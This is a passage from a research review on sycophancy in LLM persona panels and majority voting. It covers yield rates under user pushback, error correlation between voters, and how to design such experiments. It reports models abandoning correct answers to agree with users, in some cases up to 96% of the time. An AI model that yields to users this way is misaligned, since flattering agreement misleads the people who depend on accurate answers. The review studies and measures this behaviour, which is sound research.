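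Extra text can change a model's answers regardless of what the text says. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, therefore included a filler sentence as long as the instruction they were testing, and Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, gave debating agents reasoning about unrelated problems. If irrelevant text changes as many answers as a false claim does, the content of the claim is not responsible. Persona prompts likewise need to be compared with a neutral instruction of similar length. Length was not the main cause of the accuracy losses that Ferreira and colleagues measured, since it explained less than 9% of the differences between personas.

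Challenging a panel's wrong answers with correct claims tests whether it is merely stubborn. A panel that always repeats its first answer has a yield rate of zero, but it also ignores a user who has found a real mistake. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model abandoned a right answer under pushback 41.8% of the time, but the same pushback moved it from a wrong answer to the right one only 12.5% of the time. For a Llama model, the figures were 43.1% and 14.0%. Pushback did far more harm than good in both models, but a count of all changed answers would not show this.

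Small differences between prompts can also determine the result of a comparison. Gupta and colleagues re-examined SycEval, a benchmark that had found more sycophancy when an objection came before the model's answer than when it came after. At the two weakest levels of pressure, only the early objection named a wrong answer. Naming a wrong answer increased how often the model followed the user by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. When both objections named a wrong answer, the timing effect reversed in three of five tests.

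Moving the formatting instruction from the objection to the question raised yielding by 19.0 points in Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points in Qwen3-4B on the same 36 items, although the wording also changed slightly. Voters in a panel usually get a strict ballot format, while the single model may answer in free text, so the format alone could produce a difference in yielding between them.

### What to count

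Yield rates should be compared on the same set of questions. Suppose a single model is right on 70 of 100 questions before any pressure and yields on 14 of them, a rate of 20%. A panel is right on the same 70 and on 10 harder ones, where the correct answer wins by a single vote. Under pressure, the panel yields on 14 of the 70 and 8 of the 10, a rate of 27.5%. It has the higher yield rate but still ends with more right answers, 58 against 56. Researchers should therefore report the yield rate on questions that both systems first got right, along with accuracy on all questions.

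Comparing systems on the same items can still mislead if one system was more certain to begin with. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measures how far the right answer leads the suggested wrong one before the suggestion arrives, then compares flip rates within five groups of items with similar leads. A persona that makes a voter more confident in the right answer may still be useful, but it has not made the voter less responsive to pressure. Initial certainty matters a great deal. On the moral questions used by Huang and Zhang, a user's opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when a model's own answers were split than when they all agreed.

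Harmful and helpful changes of answer should be counted separately, each with its own denominator. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) defines "unsupported yielding" on items the model first got right, when the user objects without new information, and "rational updating" on items it first got wrong, when the user supplies relevant evidence. Subtracting one rate from the other makes little sense because they apply to different numbers of items. If a model starts with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, it loses nine right answers at a 10% rate of yielding but gains only one at a 10% rate of correction.

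The direction of the push also matters. Hu and Qu's voters followed 75.3% of pushes towards "unsafe" but only 16.8% of pushes towards "safe", so a test that pushed only towards "safe" would have made them look robust. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring choices with no push, with a push towards one option, and with a matched push towards the other. In one extreme case, DeepSeek V3.2 chose one of two age groups 47% of the time without a push. Adding a single sentence changed that to 2% or 95%, depending on which option the sentence favoured.

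In moral choices about whom to save, 17.7% of the statistically significant effects went against the push. In a panel, a contrarian persona might move away from a claim while an agreeable one moves towards it, leaving their average unchanged even though the claim affected both.

### Comparing the panel with its independence prediction

The independence prediction is the error rate that a panel would have if every voter kept its own error rate but erred independently of the others. When the voters' yield rates differ, the binomial formula for a single rate q no longer applies. For three voters with rates q₁, q₂ and q₃, the prediction is

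q₁q₂(1 − q₃) + q₁q₃(1 − q₂) + q₂q₃(1 − q₁) + q₁q₂q₃.

The first three terms cover the cases where exactly two voters yield, and the last covers the case where all three do. For a larger panel, the sum runs over every possible majority.

Hu and Qu made this calculation for false alarms in their panel of six models, which had no personas and needed four votes to label an item unsafe. The table adds the simpler prediction, calculated by assigning every voter the average rate.

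| Condition | Average voter | Predicted from the average rate | Predicted from each voter's own rate | Observed panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters alone | 36.4% | 13.3% | 8.6% | 21.6% |
| Invented peers give the wrong label | 87.5% | 97.1% | 100% | 100% |

When the voters answered alone, the panel raised 13 points more false alarms than predicted. The voters tended to fail on the same items, with an average error correlation of 0.33. When they were shown the wrong label, the panel's error rate exactly matched the prediction, because at least four of the six voters gave that label almost every time. The panel would have done just as badly if their errors had been independent. The simpler prediction of 97.1% is too low, and someone relying on it would wrongly attribute the remaining 2.9 points to correlation.

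The match at 100% does not show that the voters had become independent, because voters who are always wrong are wrong together whether or not their errors are linked. The comparison can detect correlation only if voters can disagree. They could when peers abstained, and the panel's rate of 43.0% was also close to the predicted 43.9%. Hu and Qu checked their predictions by shuffling each voter's errors among the items 2,000 times, which preserves each voter's error rate but removes any link between the voters' errors.

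The same method shows what the personas did in the hypothetical panel at the start, if all five have the same yield rate.

| Panel of five | Yield rate of each voter | Predicted if independent | Observed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 30% | 16.3% | 27% | 10.7 points |
| Personas | 20% | 5.8% | 18% | 12.2 points |

The panel's yield rate fell by 9 points. The lower rates of the individual voters should have reduced it by 10.5 points, but the excess grew by 1.5 points. So these personas made each voter less likely to yield without making the voters fail on different items. If the voters had instead stayed at 30% while the panel's observed rate fell from 27% to 18%, the personas would have helped by making errors coincide less.

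Researchers can estimate how much of the excess comes from some claims being harder than others by making the prediction separately for easy and hard items, as *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* did for a panel of judges.

### Artefacts

A voter that already gives the wrong answer cannot yield to peers who push for it. OLMo-2-7B, one of Hu and Qu's voters, called every item in part of their test unsafe before any peer did, so a push towards "unsafe" could not change its answer on any of them. Dropping such a voter from the average, or giving it a yield rate of zero, makes the panel look firmer than it is. Recording only a model's single most likely answer can also hide yielding. Gupta and colleagues point out that a model that yields in 20% of samples would then appear never to yield, so they drew 20 samples per item.

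Ties can be mistaken for robustness in panels with an even number of voters. Hu and Qu's rule counts a three-to-three vote as "safe". If six voters each independently choose "unsafe" half the time, the panel chooses "unsafe" only 34.4% of the time, even though the voters are no more cautious about raising an alarm. An odd number of voters prevents ties when there are two options. With more options, ties can still occur, so researchers have to choose a tie-breaking rule in advance.

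Missing answers can be just as misleading. In the debates of Ferreira and colleagues, long transcripts sometimes filled the space available to the model, so agents returned no answer and the scoring program marked them wrong. Debate seemed to trail repeated sampling by 1.84 points, but the difference was only 0.06 after the researchers reran the affected tests with more space. In a test of whether agents yield to a user, an empty ballot is neither a right answer nor agreement with the user, so the result can depend on whether the researchers count it as an error, leave it out of the vote or drop the whole item.

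When voters must choose between two options, their votes can also hide how far their opinions moved. A voter whose support for a claim rises from 45 to 55 on a scale of 100 changes its vote, while one that moves from 5 to 45 does not. A majority vote then reduces all the votes to a single yes or no. Blandfort and colleagues removed the answer "unknown" from BBQ, a test of social bias, to get two-option choices, but an uncommitted model might have preferred that answer. Yes-or-no questions have their own bias, since Huang and Zhang found that pressure moved answers towards "no" in general. Asking for a graded opinion first, and converting it to a vote afterwards, preserves the size of the change.

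Five votes on one item are not five independent observations. By the effective-number formula, 500 votes from five voters on 100 items count as about 167 independent votes if the error correlation is 0.5. The standard error of a 20% yield rate is then about 3.1 points, compared with 1.8 points if all 500 votes are treated as independent. Hu and Qu avoided this mistake by resampling whole items when they computed uncertainty, and by comparing panels only on items where all six voters had returned a usable answer in every condition. For two systems that answer the same items, a paired test uses only the items on which one system yields and the other does not.

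### An experiment for a persona panel

A suitable experiment could use one current model, five personas and about 3,000 factual questions, each with a known answer and a plausible wrong answer chosen in advance. Another 500 questions would be used only to find the persona that gives in to pressure least. Every system would use the same ballot format, and the agents would not see each other's votes.

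| Prompt | Calls per question | What the calls measure |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 5 | One call, and a vote over five |
| Five different personas | 1 each | The average persona, and the persona panel |
| The persona that yields least | 5 | One call, and a vote over five |
| A plain instruction to put accuracy first | 5 | One call, and a vote over five |

The researchers would run all 20 calls five times, twice with the question alone and once each with an irrelevant sentence, the user's wrong claim and a correct claim added. The added sentences would be of similar length. The researchers would use the first run to identify the questions that every system gets right, and the second to measure how many answers change when the prompt stays the same. This comes to 300,000 short calls, fewer than half of the 760,000 replays Huang and Zhang ran.

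Smaller effects require more questions to detect. If two systems differ on 10% of the questions, detecting a 2-point difference in yield rate with 80% probability takes about 2,000 questions that both first got right. If they differ on 15%, detecting a 9-point difference takes about 150. The researchers should also repeat the test with an objection that names no answer, because Huang and Zhang found almost no correlation between models' rankings under the two kinds of pressure (−0.01 on average).

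Comparing the persona panel with five calls without personas would measure what the personas add when the number of calls is the same. Comparing it with five calls to the firmest persona would show whether mixing personas adds anything beyond one good prompt. Mixing would have an advantage only if the panel gave in less than the firmest persona sampled five times and accepted correct claims at least as often.

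## Does a persona make one agent more or less likely to agree with the user?

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, tested how personas affect single agents, with no vote, in 13 open-weight models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. They wrote 275 personas, including a private equity partner who buys struggling factories and strips their assets, and a monk who prays all day for the relief of the world's suffering. To score how agreeable each persona was, they had each model fill in a 40-item personality questionnaire about it, covering trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy.

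Each persona then answered 4,950 messages in which a user stated an opinion, such as that schools should abolish grades, and asked for agreement. Agreement scored 1, partial agreement or partial disagreement 0.5, and disagreement 0. The persona's sycophancy score was the average. Each model also answered the same messages in the role of a generic assistant.

In nine of the 13 models, the more agreeable personas agreed with the user more. The correlation between the two scores ran from 0.22 in MiniCPM4 8B to 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. The clearest gap between the more and less agreeable halves of the personas was in OLMo 3 7B, where their averages lay 1.28 standard deviations apart. (The abstract gives a largest effect of 2.33 and the introduction credits it to SmolLM3 3B, but the results table lists 0.46 for that model.)

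Yet the same nine models agreed with the user less when they had a persona than when they had none.

| Model | No persona | Average persona | Less agreeable half | More agreeable half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

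In all nine, even the more agreeable half of the personas scored below the model without a persona. Having a persona usually affected the score more than how agreeable the persona was. The two halves differed by 2 to 8 points, while adding a persona lowered the score by 6 to 31 points on average. Some individual personas did raise the score. In OLMo 3 7B, about 5% of them scored clearly above the generic assistant.

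Three of the four exceptions are weak evidence about better models. Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with practically everything, whatever its persona. Like Gemma 3 1B and Yi 6B, it gave nearly all the characters similar questionnaire scores, so these three models may have failed to distinguish between the characters. GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model, did distinguish between them, but its agreeable personas agreed with the user no more than its other personas did.

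Shah and colleagues suggest that an explicit character gives the model something to stay consistent with. Alternatively, the habit of agreeing may belong to the default assistant, and any persona may move the model away from it. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this second explanation in *Playing Devil's Advocate*. They gave two models roles by adding patterns to their internal activity instead of using persona prompts. The patterns for a sceptic, a judge and a devil's advocate reduced agreement with users' opinions in both models, but those for a peacekeeper, a pacifist and a collaborator did not reliably increase it. In Qwen 3 32B, random patterns of the same strength also reduced agreement on average, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model, whatever the pattern.

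The name of a role also did not reliably predict whether it would make a model agree more or less with the user. Pushing Gemma 2 27B towards "scientist" made it agree less, whereas Qwen agreed less when pushed away from "scientist".

### Disagreeing in character is not judging well

Most of the opinions Shah and colleagues used have no correct answer, so a persona that rejects every opinion gets a perfect score. Llama's personas averaged 0.05, which means they flatly rejected roughly 90% or more of the opinions. This looks more like a habit of objecting than good judgement.

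The score also combines deference to the user with agreement that comes from the character's own views. The private equity partner might agree with a user who praises free markets because such a character believes in them. The researchers did not record each persona's view when the prompt left out the user's opinion, so they cannot separate the two.

The answer format is another reason for doubt. A program read the verdict from keywords such as "AGREE", which the model had to write before its reasons. The paper refers to a check against human labels in an appendix, but the appendix contains only the scoring rules. Putting the verdict first may also matter, because *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when a model cannot finish reasoning, suppressing sycophancy also suppresses its correction of real mistakes. A persona that makes such an agent less likely to agree with a mistaken user could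 therefore also make it less likely to accept a valid correction.

Another test of Llama 3.1 8B found a very different rate of agreement without a persona. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) had users describe themselves and their opinions before asking a multiple-choice question. Llama chose the answer matching the user's opinion 96% of the time with a plain prompt, and 95% of the time when told to write as the user's closest and most supportive friend. The test could hardly have detected an increase because the rate with the plain prompt was already so high.

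But the friend persona did change Llama's accuracy on questions where no user pushed an opinion. Its score fell from 55.0% to 42.6% on medical exam questions and from 74.3% to 57.9% on a test of common misconceptions, but rose from 39.0% to 64.6% on school mathematics. A persona can evidently make a voter much better or worse at the task without changing how often it agrees with the user. Under the same prompt, GPT-4o-mini lost only 2.4 points on the medical questions.

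The friend prompt comes from *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). In its main experiments, models became less accurate after being trained to write warmly. Shi and colleagues dispute that warmth caused the drop. When they trained models on the same kind of conversations without rewriting them to be warm, performance often fell as much or more.

Kelkar and colleagues checked whether less agreeable roles damage factual judgement. They tested Qwen 3 32B on eight true and eight false claims, and it gave the correct fact for all 16 with the sceptic pattern, with the judge pattern and with no pattern. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and some claims were easy, such as "water is a chemical element".

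In a much larger study, *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, An, Song and colleagues (2026) had users suggest wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from a pool of about 30,000. They varied whether the model's standing instructions favoured truth or pleasing the user, and whether the user added pressure such as insults or threats to stop using the model, but they did not vary the model's character.

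It is also unclear how well results from small models apply to current ones. According to *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026), recent benchmarks show less sycophancy in the newest models, but An and colleagues found that more advanced models were sometimes easier to manipulate.

Larger models still respond to personas. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, gave eight models the same tasks with and without a professional role. With the role, their scores for following exact instructions, such as a required format or word count, fell by 17 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 points in GPT-5.4 and up to 30 points in the others. The study did not measure agreement with users, but an agent that ignores the ballot format may lose its vote.

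### Advising a user and debating one

An agent's role can also come from the situation, without any assigned persona. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models a short invented profile of the user's age, work and personality. Another model then compared each answer with one written without the profile. If the profile made no difference, the answers written with it should win half the comparisons.

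When users asked for personal advice, a profile of the user made the models more willing to challenge the user's view of the problem. The answer written with the profile was the more accepting one in only 26.8% of comparisons. In debates, the profile had the opposite effect. After the user disagreed with the model's position, the answer written with the profile was more open to the user's side in 72.6% of comparisons. A description of Washington, DC, of similar length had no effect on the one model tested with it, so extra text alone does not explain these results.

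Kelley and Riedl conclude that models behave as advisers in one setting and as peers in the other, and that knowing the user strengthens whichever role they are in. But the two settings also differed in their questions and in what the judge compared, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the role. In the debates, "open" meant hedged and less confident wording, which an agent can adopt without changing its vote. When Qwen3 235B debated for ten rounds, arguments that drew heavily on the opponent's personal experience made it reverse its position significantly more often, but the profile alone did not.

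On law and philosophy questions with known answers, the profile had no systematic effect on how often the models accepted a user's wrong answer. This gives little reason to expect that telling the family doctor agent about the user would change its vote on the paracetamol question. The profile might matter more if the panel were deciding what the user should do about chronic pain.

### Lenient and strict judges

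*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) measured how personas affect accuracy when there is a correct verdict. Small models were given the reference answer and judged whether a student's answer was correct. Each combination of model, persona and reply length produced 64,824 judgements. The six personas included a lenient judge, told to give partial credit and forgive errors, and a strict one.

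| Judge | Reply | No persona | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Short verdict | 86.8% | 76.6% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Long reasoning | 83.7% | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | Short verdict | 88.2% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | Long reasoning | 87.6% | 86.5% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Short verdict | 89.5% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | Long reasoning | 87.9% | 88.0% | 87.8% |

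The lenient persona lowered Llama's score by 10.2 points when it gave short verdicts, and the strict persona lowered Phi-4-mini's by 11.9 points when it reasoned at length. Laddha and colleagues think that the lenient judge accepted wrong answers because they looked like reasonable attempts, and that the strict judge's own reasoning led it to reject right answers. Long reasoning may give a persona more text through which to influence the verdict.

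Personas barely changed the accuracy of the best judges. With short verdicts, accuracy varied across the six personas by 0.08 points for Qwen3-14B and 0.55 points for Phi-4, a larger relative of Phi-4-mini. Personas can also improve accuracy. Qwen3-4B's short verdicts were more accurate under all six, by up to 2.2 points.

This test measured accuracy, not sycophancy, because no user pressed a claim. It does show that a persona can shift a model's standard for saying "correct" even when the model can see the right answer. A voter applies the same kind of standard when asked to approve or reject a user's claim.

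### Two or three agreeable members out of five

These differences between personas can decide a panel's vote. Suppose that agreeable personas always accept a user's claim and the others never do. A panel of five that decides by majority vote would then reject every claim if it had two agreeable members and accept every claim if it had three. Replacing a toxicologist with a supportive family doctor could therefore determine the answer before any agent considers the evidence.

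The switch is less abrupt if agreeable personas accept a false claim 80% of the time and the others 10% of the time, all independently. If two of the five members are agreeable, both accept the claim 64% of the time, but a majority needs a third vote, and at least one of the other three members provides it only 27% of the time. Including the less likely ways to reach three votes, the panel accepts 18% of false claims. If three members are agreeable, all three accept 51% of the time, which is already a majority, and the panel accepts 59% of false claims in total. Changing one persona raises the average member's acceptance rate by 14 percentage points and the panel's by 40.

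If these personas agree or disagree by character, without judging the claim, they accept true claims at the same rates as false ones. The panel with two agreeable members then rejects 82% of true claims, so its rejection of false ones is of little use.

Shah and colleagues measured much smaller gaps. Mistral 7B had the widest in points, scoring 0.33 with the more agreeable half of the personas and 0.25 with the other half. If these scores are treated as each voter's chance of agreeing, a panel of five would agree with the user 14% of the time with two members from the agreeable half and 16% with three. A panel of five Mistral voters without personas would agree 43% of the time. For ordinary characters like these, using personas at all would matter far more than adding or removing one agreeable member. The number of agreeable members becomes decisive when the personas are extreme, or when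 the model follows them as closely as Llama followed the lenient judge.

All these panel figures assume that the voters err independently, which is doubtful when every persona runs on the same model.

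## Do personas make the voters' errors independent?

Personas can make voters differ in their wording, in their opinions, or in which questions they get wrong. A vote on factual questions needs the last kind of difference. Suppose the pharmacist, the toxicologist and the family doctor all accept 8 grams of paracetamol a day as safe. The pharmacist refers to a leaflet, the toxicologist discusses the liver and the doctor reassures the user, so their answers read differently, but all three are still wrong. They might also disagree about whether supermarkets should sell paracetamol, but that wouldn't affect their vote on the dose.

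To calculate the error correlation, researchers need questions with known answers and a record of how each voter answered every question. Many studies of persona diversity ask for opinions, so they have no known answers to check against.

### Differences of opinion

*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) put 100 open-ended questions from real users to seven chat models. Each model answered 20 times without a persona and once as each of 20 characters, whose descriptions came in four lengths. Another model extracted the opinions from the answers, and Yao measured how much those opinions differed in meaning.

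A single sentence naming an occupation, such as "You are an elementary school teacher", produced most of the gain in diversity of opinions. Adding a name, age, race and location did not consistently increase diversity further, and in three models it reduced it. About 60 more words on education, income, religion and politics changed almost nothing, although also adding a short life story helped a little. The one-sentence role increased diversity 2.5 times as much as the best of the simple alternatives, which included a higher sampling temperature and an instruction to consider diverse perspectives.

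The extraction step discarded factual statements, so Yao's experiment could not have detected a change in factual errors.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models 1,144 much more detailed characters, each with 26 attributes. They compared the characters' answers to a 44-item personality questionnaire with those of 2,058 people. The human answers varied in many independent ways, with an estimated local dimension of 14.4. For seven of the eight models, the estimate was only 4.6 to 7.3. For the eighth it was 22.3, but that model's characters resembled very few real people. Xiao and colleagues call this loss of variety persona collapse, and increasing the number of characters from 50 to 1,100 did not fix it.

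On 17 of 131 moral scenarios the collapse was complete, with all 1,144 characters played by Qwen3-4B choosing the same rating. But how much a model's characters varied on one task did not predict how much they varied on another. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, gave the middle answer to 84% of the personality items, yet used the widest range of ratings of any model on the moral scenarios. A designer who checks that personas differ on one kind of question therefore cannot assume they will differ on the questions the panel has to decide.

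Personas can also produce lasting differences in behaviour. In Riedl (2025), *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, ten GPT-4.1 agents in each group guessed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. With personas, individual agents developed stable tendencies, such as guessing higher than the others. Such differences are useful when agents have to divide up a total, but they give no reason to expect that one agent will recall a drug dose correctly when another does not.

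### How similar the errors of different models are

For hidden scores, Li and Hai estimated a median of 1.00 (mean 0.84) for repeated samples from one model and an average of about 0.6 for open-weight models from different families. Personas vary the prompt but not the model, so one might expect them to fall between these two values.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple measured the correlation between the errors themselves. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 1,000 pairs of sentences. They had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The error correlation averaged 0.391 over the 36 pairs of judges, with a range of 0.161 to 0.603. Putting the average into the effective-number formula gives

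9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 votes.

Five such judges would already be worth 1.95 votes, and no number of them could be worth more than 1/0.391 = 2.56.

The two studies' results are closer than they look, because 0.6 is a correlation between hidden scores and 0.391 is a correlation between errors. Kohli's judges were right about two thirds of the time, and for voters of that accuracy, a correlation of 0.6 between hidden scores corresponds to one of about 0.40 between errors.

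Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The actual panel reached 72.0%, and its best member, Qwen3-32B, reached 71.8% alone. On two further sets of 1,000 items, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the original 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Kohli also tried giving better judges more weight, but the standard methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected from independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

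Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, because the sentence pairs come from a collection built to study human disagreement. But differences in how much people disagreed explained only 7% of the gap in the main analysis and 13.5% in a finer one. On the items that all nine judges got wrong, 51% of the mistakes were pairs wrongly labeled as contradictions.

### How similar the errors of personas are

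Few experiments report error correlations between personas on the same model. In one that does, Upravitelev and colleagues had personas compare stories for narrative similarity. Eighteen of the 31 personas were specialists with a method of interpretation, such as a postcolonial critic or a psychoanalyst, and the other 13 were lay characters, such as a taxi driver and a pirate.

| Model | Error correlation, specialists | Error correlation, lay characters | Average persona | Vote of all 31 |
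|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.37 | 0.41 | 69.1% | 74.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.52 | 0.62 | 71.9% | 74.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.21 | 0.24 | 57.0% | 60.8% |

The personas on gpt-oss-20b had the most independent errors and the worst results. With two possible answers, guessing is right half the time, and this model did only slightly better. Low error correlation is valuable only when voters are usually right. Voters who guess at random have an error correlation of zero, so the effective-number formula counts each of them as a full vote, although they contribute nothing.

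Much of the variety also came from ordinary randomness. When the researchers asked each gpt-oss persona the same question ten times, it gave its most common answer in 72% of the runs on average, compared with 83% for Qwen and 92% for Gemma. They then kept only each persona's most common answer to each question, which removes most of the randomness, and measured agreement between personas on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for Qwen, 0.72 for Gemma and 0.49 for gpt-oss. If both answers are correct equally often, the error correlations in the table imply that single votes agreed less, at about 0.5 for Qwen, 0.65 for Gemma and 0.25 for gpt-oss. A good part of the apparent independence for Qwen and gpt-oss was therefore random variation, which repeated sampling without personas might also have produced.

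The specialists' errors were less correlated than the lay characters' in all three models. But on Gemma the specialists were also less accurate (71.0% against 73.1%), and so was a vote among them (74.1% against 74.5%). The feminist literary critic was right only 66.2% of the time on Gemma, while the eighth-grade student, described in his instructions as "not the best student", was right 74.5% of the time. An interpretive method can make a persona's errors differ from those of other personas by directing the model to features that do not matter for the task.

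When the votes from all three models were pooled, the specialists did score higher, 76.0% against 75.3%. Upravitelev and colleagues read this as a benefit of interpretive diversity, but the difference is one or two of the 200 items, so it is weak evidence.

The case for persona voting rests more on the comparison with individual personas. The vote of 31 personas beat every individual persona on Qwen and gpt-oss, and tied with the eighth-grade student on Gemma. A vote across all 93 combinations of persona and model scored 75.8%, which Upravitelev and colleagues compare with 67.7% for the best persona. This overstates the gain from voting, because 67.7% is that persona's average over three models, including the weak gpt-oss. The best single persona on a single model scored 74.5%, only 1.3 points below the vote. Even that gain may not come from the personas, since there was no persona-free run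 to compare.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) measured error correlations between an advocate, a domain expert and a sceptic who judged whether evidence supported a text. Across all four datasets, the advocate's and domain expert's errors had a correlation of 0.86, so these two were almost equivalent to a single voter. The sceptic's errors had a correlation of 0.52 with the advocate's and 0.65 with the domain expert's. The average across the three pairs was 0.67, which makes the three personas equivalent to 1.3 independent voters. The personas spoke in turn, so part of the correlation may come from earlier speakers influencing later ones.

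The sceptic was much more independent on two of the datasets, where its errors had correlations of only 0.29 and 0.38 with the advocate's. This is probably because an advocate tends to accept unsupported claims and a sceptic tends to reject supported ones, so they rarely fail on the same item. Assigning opposed roles therefore has an advantage, but a three-member panel can easily lose it, because the advocate and the domain expert outvote the sceptic when they make the same mistake. The sceptic's veto did not solve this problem because the majority vote came before the sceptic could use it.

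### Whether the added variety improves the answers

In *MARS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested personas by adding them to a system that already worked without them. One agent writes an answer, reviewers judge it separately, and another agent reads the reviews and decides whether the answer needs revision. The agents don't vote, so this is not strictly a panel. In the persona version, the reviewers had contrasting characters, such as a conservative one and an aggressive one.

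Across five models and three sets of questions, personas lowered accuracy in 11 of the 15 comparisons, raised it in three and left it unchanged in one. On average, accuracy fell by 1.1 points. All three gains were on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and the largest was 3.7 points. Each score comes from three runs of only 100 questions, so the individual differences are unreliable, but together they give no sign of a general benefit.

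After reading the reviews, Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the reviewers' comments already differed through random variation, and the personas added little more. The second is that the aggressive reviewers also criticised correct answers, which led to unnecessary revisions. The first explanation is only an impression, because they did not measure error correlation, but it fits the results for Qwen and gpt-oss in the narrative-similarity experiment.

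Giving voters different methods of solving a problem did not improve the vote on competition mathematics in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), though it seems more promising than giving them different characters. The methods included starting from small cases and working backwards. No prompt change moved the score by more than about two points, whereas replacing gpt-oss-20b with the larger gpt-oss-120b raised it from 31.0 to 39.3, with eight votes in each case.

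One reason may be that accuracy and independence trade off. A model's usual approach to a problem is often its best one, and a voter made to use another approach makes new errors without necessarily avoiding the old ones. This is consistent with the debates of Ferreira and colleagues, in which personas removed more than half of the gain from extra calls.

### Changing the model instead of the persona

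A fair comparison between using different personas and using different models needs to test both on the same items. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) at Amazon came close in *SynthAVE*. They had seven models from different companies check whether each of 12,726 product descriptions supported a stated fact, for instance that a laptop stand is silver. Each model did this under three prompts. One gave direct instructions, one added a formal structure and examples, and one assigned a role with detailed guidelines. Only the last prompt had a persona, and the prompts also differed in other ways.

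The errors of one model under two prompts had an average correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for two different models. Over all pairs of the 21 judges, the average was 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

| Panel | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 88.0% |
| One model, three prompts | 89.9% |
| Three models, one prompt | 91.8% |
| Seven models, one prompt | 93.2% |
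| Seven models, three prompts | 95.2% |

With three votes, varying the model brought twice the gain of varying the prompt. Even so, the best single judge, at 92.1%, did slightly better than the average panel of three models. Unlike Kohli's panel, the full panel of 21 clearly beat its best member, by about three points.

Part of that lead may come from the scoring. Scarinci and colleagues sent a label to an expert only if the majority of the 21 judges disputed it, and accepted the other 89% without review. If the judges shared an error that matched the original label, the error counted as a correct answer. This favours the full panel and makes the judges' errors look less correlated than they were. The effect is probably small, because an expert who checked 400 of the accepted labels rejected only 3%.

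Models from different companies can still make the same errors. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave four models the same 300 claims and evidence. They measured how much more often two models were right or wrong together than their accuracies alone would predict, on a scale from 0 (no more often) to 1 (always together). For two equally accurate models, this measure equals the correlation between their errors.

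| Pair of models | Similarity of errors |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B (different families) | 0.78 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B and Qwen 3.5 27B (same family) | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B (different families) | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B (different families) | 0.28 |

Qwen 27B and Gemma were both wrong on 124 claims, and on 115 of these they gave the same wrong verdict. Both tended to answer that there was not enough information. They did so for a claim that named two men sentenced to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque, where the evidence described the crime and the sentences but did not name the men. The smaller Qwen model accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had. In this test, whether models made the same errors depended more on how much evidence they required than on which company had trained them.

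The pair with the most independent errors included the weakest model, Nemotron. It was right on only 99 claims, compared with 186 for Qwen 9B, so its different errors would have been of little use in a vote. gpt-oss also had both low similarity and low accuracy in the story experiment.

Pavlíček and colleagues also tested roles in an earlier experiment, in which a single 9-billion-parameter Qwen model played every part in a hearing. Agents argued for and against a claim, and an auditor checked their quotations. A fixed rule, with no vote, then turned the approved findings into a verdict. The hearings reached a verdict on 50 of 100 claims and got 22 of them wrong. When the same model acted as a single judge, it got all 22 of those claims wrong too. The judge was wrong on 25 of the 50 claims overall, so if the errors had been independent, it would have been wrong on only about 11 of the 22.

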